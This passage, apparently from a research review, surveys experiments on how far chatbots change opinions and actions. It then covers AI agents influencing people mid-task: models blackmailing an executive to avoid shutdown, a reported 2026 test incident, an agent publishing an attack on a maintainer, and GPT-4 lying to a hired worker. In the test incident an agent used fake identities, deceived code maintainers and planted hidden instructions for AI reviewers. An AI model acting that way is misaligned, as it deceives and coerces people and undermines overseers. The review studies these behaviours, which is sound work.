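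The experiments also provide little evidence about a ranking system that aims at a chosen belief. The platforms' own feeds were ranked mainly for engagement, and any effect on opinions could have been accidental. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues did choose posts to try to change an attitude, and they moved it by about two degrees. But their systems followed fixed rules and never learned which posts had changed a particular person's mind. A system rewarded whenever a user became more favourable to, say, a new tax could try different posts on millions of people and keep using whatever worked. Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries that could steer people's choices in simple games in much this way. No published experiment appears to have tried this with political beliefs on a real feed, so the small effects of engagement ranking do not set an upper limit on what such a system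 could do.

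## How far AI conversation changes opinions and actions

Researchers have used training to make chatbots better at changing political opinions, which they have not done with feeds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o argued about politics. This model predicted how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With replies chosen this way, the small model Llama-3.1-8B moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement instead of about 6, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

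### Facts, and how many of them

The same experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. UK adults rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, moved people by 11.8 points. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% further than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

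How a company trained its model mattered more than the model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, while using ten times as much computing power in initial training added about 1.6 points.

The researchers also told the models to try different techniques. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction did better than telling the models to appeal to the person's moral values or to use "deep canvassing", a sympathetic style of conversation that political campaigners use on doorsteps. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion on average.

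Many of the extra claims were wrong. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many, because telling a model to make things up increased its errors without making it more persuasive.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders, who could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. After coaching with transcripts and practice against the AI, the debaters scored 9.7, but this improvement could be due to chance.

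The AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. People could hardly tell which claims were false, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

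### From agreeing to acting

An agent usually needs people to do something, and people who report more agreement may not act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign real petitions from British campaign groups, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. In two studies with 14,779 people, the chatbot talked to participants for about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the group, and clicked to sign.

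The conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something unrelated. Other actions changed less. In the first study, participants gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the campaign group. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a dull task that raised money for the group, but that result depended heavily on one petition about child poverty.

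The instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The second study compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Any mixture of the others | +23.7 points |
| Make a concrete plan for when and how to act | +21.2 points |
| Lead the person from small commitments to larger ones | +20.6 points |
| Give facts about the issue | +16.2 points |

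The other four fell between these extremes. Giving facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first study, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Across the eight strategies in the second study, the correlation was 0.18.

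These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 before researchers could rule out chance. All eight also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. It is safe to conclude that a study of opinions is a poor guide to which method will get people to act, but not that opinions are irrelevant to action.

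The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Suppose Priya already thinks Britain should plant more trees but has never acted on it. A chatbot can't change her opinion much, but it can get her to sign today. Tom opposes the idea, and the same conversation may leave him less hostile but still unwilling to sign. Campaigners call this the difference between persuading people and mobilising them, and surveys that measure only opinions will miss the effect on Priya.

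### Money and larger decisions

AI has also persuaded people to give more to charity. In the last part of the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After a ten-minute text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. These canvassers do not normally work by typing to strangers.

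An AI model that succeeds in changing one kind of action may not succeed with another. In their study of public policy, finance and health, Akbulut and colleagues gave each participant a chance to make a commitment in principle and a chance to commit money. On policy, talking to the model made people more likely to agree to sign a petition than reading information cards did, but had no clear effect on whether they donated part of their bonus. In finance, it made people more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen investment, but had no clear effect on whether they asked to see a financial adviser. In health, neither kind of commitment clearly increased. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure.

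No one in these experiments was asked to give up more than a few dollars. There is some evidence about larger decisions from people who had asked for advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. But people who want advice have already decided to listen, and the experiment relied on their own reports of what they did. An agent that wants a manager to risk a job, or an engineer to break a security rule, would be asking for much more than a signature, and the petition results don't show how often it would succeed.

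### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

An assistant can also influence a choice through how it presents the options. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

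| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

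The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Placement alone did little, since someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Persuasion without disclosure raised the share of people who picked one by 34 percentage points over placement in the same chatbot, changing the choice of about one person in three. Concealed persuasion changed the choice of about one in seven. With the warning and labels, the share fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

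Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence because it had to use milder methods. When it was free to persuade, it praised the sponsored books and described them at greater length. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached warnings to the other books or given them short, flat descriptions. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. An agent that has to show its manager three plans could favour one by describing the other two briefly and adding a caveat to each.

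The stakes were low, which probably made people easier to steer. The chatbot searched the catalogue for books that fitted each request, so a sponsored book was often a reasonable answer. At the end, the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 61% and 70% of each group took it, so most people did not care much which book they had. People whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to take the dollar than the others. After the researchers explained what had happened, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

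### Eight weeks of passing remarks

The people in these experiments were paid to take part, and the conversation was always about the thing the chatbot was promoting. In the eight-week field test by Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski, people used a chatbot for whatever they liked. The three political scientists built an assistant with web search, voice and image features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

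- One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- A second group had the normal assistant throughout.
- A third group also had the normal assistant, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The assistant's hidden instructions were to add one or two sentences about basic income where they fitted naturally, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose the topic because few people have firm views on it and it comes up easily when someone mentions work or money. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

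Even so, basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added suggested questions and economic news to everyone's home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group had never seen it mentioned. Other political subjects would have had even fewer opportunities to come up, since immigration appeared in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

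The covert arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If people had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have changed support by about one percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

Low exposure is an obvious explanation for the difference, and a rough calculation shows how much it can explain. Suppose that the 40% who never met the topic did not move at all. The other 60% must then account for the whole effect:

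> average shift among people who met the topic = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, about 10.6 times that of the eight weeks of covert argument (0.034 SD). Among only the people who came across the topic, the covert effect was 0.057 SD, so the open conversation was still about 6.3 times as effective. If the assistant had reached everyone with the same sort of remark, the overall covert effect would have risen to that level, closing only about 7% of the gap. The weakness of the remarks therefore explains much more of the difference than low exposure does.

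Some mentions of basic income did not argue for the assigned side, so Kalla and colleagues made a stricter estimate that counted only people who had met a real argument. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The remarks had a weak effect for several reasons. They were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. They also gave people little reason to think about the subject. The effect of some remarks had worn off by the time of the survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the final 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those who met an argument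 was 0.14 SD. People in that group may have been unusual in other ways, but the figure suggests that fading explains some of the gap between the remarks and the open conversation.

The two models that ran the assistant were able to persuade people. In a separate test, a single conversation about basic income moved views on it by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

More arguments might not have changed users' views further either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings to argue they would give the assistant. The third of users with the most predicted openings then saw more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

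People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, with differences of 0.11 to 0.13 SD. They did not use it any less during the study. A company that wanted a larger effect could train its chatbot to be more persuasive or have it raise the subject more often, but this would make the effort easier to detect.

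### What knowing the user adds

Giving chatbots personal information about users has so far made their political arguments only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts found the same for written messages. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also trained the models on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point, while the instruction to use facts added 2.3.

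How much an AI assistant sways everyday decisions may depend on its tone. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and Verberne (2026) tested an assistant that argued against an expert's recommendation. Tailoring its answers to the user's situation or giving it a warm manner made it less persuasive on its own, but doing both made it more persuasive. The experiment did not establish why, but people may find it odd when a cold system knows a lot about them.

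*Tailored to you*, a short study of relationship advice, also found mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had their answers to a long questionnaire, another's could draw on earlier conversations, and a third's had no information about them. After the first day, people with either personalised version were about 0.4 SD less willing to take its advice. The amount of personal information can't fully explain this, because the version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. The chatbot's instructions for personalising answers may have put people off.

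People in all three groups then became more willing to take advice, felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent. Familiarity had a clearer effect than personal data. But the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them. A good memory might therefore help an agent learn what its user cares about, even if using that knowledge in an argument made it little more persuasive.

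Personal details may be more useful when they bear directly on the choice. In the book experiment, people chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot had linked those books to tastes they had just described. This was also a correlation, but a causal link is plausible, because knowing that a reader loves sea stories is more helpful for recommending a book than knowing a voter's age is for choosing a persuasive argument on tax.

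### How long the effects last

Much of the change in people's opinions fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the later contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. About four and a half months after the conversation about Save the Children, people received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

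Kalla and colleagues tracked a smaller effect over nine weeks. Before their main experiment, they had the assistant argue that social media is good for mental health while participants did a paid task on that subject. This moved views by 0.17 SD compared with a balanced version. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. They had also planned to check how long the effects on views of basic income lasted, but cancelled that survey because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.36 SD effect remained a month later.

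Repeated open persuasion is another gap in the research. Most of these studies measured the effect of one or two conversations, and the field test repeated only brief remarks. A person who argues with the same trusted assistant every week might be persuaded further each time, or might soon have heard all its arguments.

It matters less that persuasion fades if the action it led to is hard to undo. Priya's signature stays on the petition even if she forgets the conversation. An agent that needs a repair approved only has to keep the volunteer persuaded until they click a button, but one that wants its overseers to leave it running for a year would have to keep persuading them.

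### When the persuader has its own aims

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told the AI system to persuade people, so the results, like those of the laboratory games, cannot show whether an agent would choose to do so on its own. An agent pursuing its own task would also work under different conditions from those in the experiments.

The assistant in the field test failed partly because users rarely gave it an opening to raise its subject. An agent that needs permission can ask for it, and the person expects to read the request, so the open conversation is a better comparison than the field test. However, a busy manager may spend ten seconds on a request, while the people in the contest with debaters talked for a median of 14 minutes. The AI's lead over those debaters disappeared when it had to write short messages slowly, so it might also lose much of its advantage in a fifty-word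 approval request.

An agent may need to persuade only one person rather than an electorate. Small average effects are less useful for this, because shifting a whole population by one percentage point can decide an election, but shifting one reviewer's opinion slightly usually won't change the reviewer's decision. Even a large effect leaves many people unpersuaded. In the contest with debaters, 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it straight after talking to the AI, but the rest still did not.

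The agent can improve its odds by choosing whom to approach. Suppose that any one of five maintainers can approve a repair, that each would normally do so with a probability of 10%, and that a persuasive conversation raises this to 20%. If their decisions are independent, an agent that persuades all five has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). Simply asking all five would give it a 41% chance, about twice the 20% chance from persuading only one. The petition studies suggest that finding a maintainer who already agrees and getting that person to act would work even better. However, maintainers talk to each other, and five identical appeals may make them suspicious.

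An agent can also trade or make threats, and it may control what the person knows, as the chatbot did in the book experiment. The political experiments left all of this out, so they may underestimate what a capable agent could achieve.

Other differences would make an agent's task harder. Most participants had little to lose by agreeing. In the contest with debaters, the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A company's reviewer usually knows that a request comes from an AI agent, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The reviewer may also have to answer for a bad decision, can consult colleagues, and often knows the subject well. Some requests are also easy to check. The code library's volunteer can run the tests on a proposed repair, while someone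 in a seven-minute chat about nuclear weapons has little chance to verify anything.

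## AI agents that set out to influence people during a task

To find out whether an agent would try to influence people unprompted, researchers have to give it a different task and observe how it treats people who hinder that task.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic published the best-known tests of this kind in June 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed 16 language models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read and send emails. In the main scenario, a model's instructions gave it the goal of making American industry more competitive. Emails in its inbox showed that the company was adopting a strategy that conflicted with this goal, and that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

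Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown, which is coercion rather than manipulation. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario. In an adapted version, o3 blackmailed Kyle in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

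The researchers also ran a version in which the company's strategy suited the model's goal and nobody planned to replace the model. The emails still revealed the affair, but no model used it for blackmail. This comes close to Ward and colleagues' test for a plan, because the models stopped making threats once they had nothing to gain from them. Either a conflicting strategy or a planned replacement was enough on its own to lead some models to blackmail Kyle.

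One result fits the theory of instrumental goals less well. When the researchers told the models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, most blackmailed less often, but they still did so fairly often. An agent that cared only about American industry would have had little reason to object to being replaced. The models may not have believed what they were told, or they may have been imitating the many stories in which a computer fights being shut down.

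The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived, and the researchers largely agreed. They had closed off most of the milder options and placed the secret and the threat so close together that a model might have taken the affair as a hint. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) criticised research on AI scheming more generally. They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and on describing animals in human terms.

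This objection is a good reason not to treat the 96% figure as a forecast of what email agents do in real offices, but it explains the models' behaviour less well. If they had simply been playing along with an obvious test, we would expect a model to blackmail more often when it recognised the test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. What a model says may not match whatever determines its behaviour, but the difference is large.

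Newer models do much better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in it. But the scenario is now famous, and the results for Opus 4 suggest that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test.

### The July 2026 incident

The agent that AISI caught in July 2026 was dealing with real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on a hacking exercise, in which an agent must find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The agents could use the real internet, for example to download tools. On 28 July, security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise.

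| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears. Even if they misbehaved in 6% of runs on average, they would have about a 7% chance of completing 44 runs without an incident.

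XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the main agent first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then decided that the simulated network took software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and searched there for a project the network might use. It chose a project belonging to a developer who had nothing to do with the exercise and wrote a malicious change to its code. The change could take effect only if a maintainer approved it.

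The agent put most of its remaining effort into getting that approval. It researched the maintainers, used several false identities to press one of them to accept the change, and sent emails urging approval. When an outside developer inspected the code and warned that it was malicious, the agent posted reassurances from an invented account. It called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to fix it while trying to put the malicious code back. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its reply to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair".

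The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A human maintainer refused the change, and the agent carried on until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

It also targeted other AI systems. It planted hidden instructions for the AI assistants that developers use to review code, and one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined, the agent tried to steer an AI reviewer it expected to meet.

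Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI says the agent took these actions to complete its task and that the deception was a by-product. The agent's incentives help explain why it chose deception over honest argument. No maintainer would knowingly accept malicious code, so once the agent had settled on this plan, it could succeed only by hiding the facts. Being caught also had few consequences for the agent, because it could create a new identity when people distrusted the old one, and it had no reputation to protect after the run ended.

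### How much the test conditions explain

UK AISI concedes that its test setup enabled such behaviour to some degree. It had left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it did not think models with safety training needed to be told. The models it tested in these configurations were not on sale to the public.

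In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited access to the network that the agent needed for the intended solution, which made the task look impossible. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this error, the agent tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. A hard or impossible task probably makes an agent more likely to look for unusual routes, but this cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

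The task also matters, because a hacking exercise rewards an agent for getting past defences, and people are often the weakest defence. Lying to someone is a smaller step for an agent that is already trying to break into a network than for one that is booking a hotel. The incident is therefore better evidence about agents doing security work than about agents in general.

AISI's technical report also records points at which Mythos 5 held back from more extensive hacking, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*. Even so, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the conduct of the company's own model as "a severe form of dishonesty".

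### Whether the agent thought the people were real

During the run, the agent referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Hacking exercises sometimes include invented employees, so the agent could have innocently mistaken real people for fictional ones. If so, the incident would show poor judgement more than a willingness to deceive real people.

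AISI investigated this possibility in a second study, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduced in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change. An agent on a long task occasionally has to summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 steps, while another AI system simulated the internet so that Mythos 5 could not harm anyone.

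The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation. With about four of the added statements in the summary, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 statements it went on with the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

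An explicit prohibition stopped Mythos 5 most of the time, reducing the count from 25 to 3, but knowing that the maintainer was a real outsider made no visible difference to what it did. The model seems to have treated the missing rule as permission, even when it could state why the attack was wrong. Developers who rely on an agent to work out whom it may deceive are therefore taking a larger risk than those who set clear limits, although clear limits were not fully reliable either.

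Like Mythos 5, five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

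The reasons that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted how often each appeared in its answers:

| Mythos 5's reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains an instruction file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use such assistants |
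| The maintainer's profile or project page invites contributions | 49% | So do those of many real developers |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer is the solution |
| A real exercise would never allow an attack on an outsider | 17% | This again assumes that the exercise allows the attack |

Every invalid argument supported the same conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could go ahead. Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated the longer it worked on the task. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the job. They describe this evidence as indirect because they do not know how Anthropic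 trained the model.

This makes the innocent-mistake explanation less convincing but does not rule it out. The maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so models that suspected this were right. The researchers also relied on models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced their actions. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replays with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people, so there is often no sign that the model had reached a view about the maintainer.

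Whether a false belief excuses the behaviour may matter less than it seems, because people cannot rely on an agent's good values to protect them if its beliefs about them shift towards whatever makes its task easier. Such an agent may refuse to manipulate a volunteer it believes is real, but still manipulate a real volunteer it has convinced itself is a fictional character. In a related finding from the October studies, XenoSpectrum reports that agents that recognised the harm early were less likely to attack, but those that had begun an attack almost never stopped.

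### Lower rates in newer models

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each of eight models through every exercise two to five times. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and made it possible to attack an outsider, such as a volunteer who maintains a free code library.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
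|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
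| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These are rates of attempted attack, and an agent can attack someone without trying to persuade them. The researchers counted false identities and attempts to influence a human reviewer separately. Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 27% of runs and tried to influence a reviewer in 6%. For the other models, the two rates were closer together.

The last column shows why the low figures may be misleading. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it mostly gave up because of obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate could be higher than 8%.

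Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, and the two October investigations disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate better training from a better ability to recognise tests. The possibility that the exercise was a test of conduct came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning. A model that suspects such a test has a reason to behave well that it would not have during real tasks.

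The 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra may overstate how often it would attack real people. In 89% of runs, it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. But the attacks were outside its instructions either way, and a model can wrongly decide that a person isn't real, as Mythos 5 did.

Mythos 5 had not stood out in tests before its release. Anthropic had described it as behaving roughly like Opus 4.8, the model that attacked outsiders in 8% of AISI's simulated exercises. The difference between 8% and 60% is partly due to Opus 4.8's memory problem, but it still suggests that general tests of conduct can fail to predict how an agent will treat people during a long and frustrating task.

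### A rejected contribution in ordinary use

The clearest public case outside a test comes from Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular code library for drawing charts. He described it in a February 2026 blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun had submitted a change intended to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution and had set this easy task aside for newcomers.

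The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work on the library and published an article naming him. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position, and compared his speed improvements with the one he had turned down. The agent later published an apology. Shambaugh did not accept the change, but he noticed that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

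The agent's owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that nobody had told the agent to write the article. Its standing instructions, however, were to have strong opinions and not let people intimidate it. Such an agent could easily write an angry article without expecting to achieve anything, since the internet is full of angry articles by people whose work was rejected. The agent could also have meant to shame Shambaugh into changing his mind. One published episode is not enough to show whether it was acting on a trained tendency or a plan, and the only evidence about the owner's role is the owner's own account.

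The distinction made little practical difference to Shambaugh. He maintains software that many people use, and an agent had publicly attacked him for refusing its code. A maintainer with something to hide, or with less experience of public arguments, might have given in. If such attacks became common, they could also make maintainers who had never experienced one less willing to refuse code, for fear of abuse.

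It is hard to know how rare these cases are. UK AISI said in August 2026 that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the largest search so far, a scan of about 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The scan found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, and no others of similar severity. But the transcripts came from sources such as evaluations and training, and the scan first looked for signs of internet access. An agent that misled its own user in a private conversation would not have left such signs.

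### Asking, paying and hiring

Agents usually influence people in much duller ways, such as asking permission to run a command or paying someone to deliver beer.

In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, an experiment called Project Vend. The model could not move stock itself, so it asked employees of a partner company, Andon Labs, to fill the shelves for an hourly fee. Customers influenced the model more successfully than it influenced them, talking it into discounts and free items, and the shop lost money.

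The AI Village, a project by the non-profit Sage, has given groups of agents open-ended goals and let anyone watch. In spring 2025 its agents raised about $2,000 for charity, mostly by asking for donations online. That June they invited people to a story reading in a San Francisco park, and 23 came. Both efforts worked without any reported deception, although the audience was largely people already interested in the project.

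Requests that agents make openly can still mislead people. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an article by the same project, examined about 300 emails that its Claude agents sent to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most contained errors or invented claims, which made the agents' work sound more successful than it was. The agents had also invented most of the email addresses, so few people received the messages. Given this carelessness, the deception probably wasn't carefully planned, but the emails would still have misled the people who received them.

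An agent can also lie to people it hires. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a test before the model's release in 2023, in which researchers had it try to get past an online check meant to keep out bots. The model turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, who asked as a joke whether it was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the check. GPT-4 needed considerable help from the researchers, who carried out steps it could not perform itself. As with the maintainer in July 2026, the agent would probably have lost the person's help if it had told the truth.

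### What the agents needed people for

In each of these cases, a person controlled something the agent's task required, or was about to replace the agent. Kyle could cancel a shutdown, the maintainer could approve code, and the shop's helpers could lift boxes. The argument about useful means predicts this pattern. The main July agent turned to a maintainer only after its permitted methods had failed, which suggests it had no particular preference for working through people.

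An agent that wanted control over people for its own sake, or as a general reserve for any future goal, would collect favours and secrets before it needed them, look for people to influence during tasks it could finish alone, and keep up its false identities after the task was done. None of the published cases shows this behaviour. The accounts that an agent left for others in July come closest, but they were for use in the same exercise. The models that blackmailed Kyle to avoid being replaced by a model with the same goal may have valued their own survival. That is different from wanting power over people, and even more different from the permanent control over humanity that Thorstad says the catastrophic version of the argument needs.

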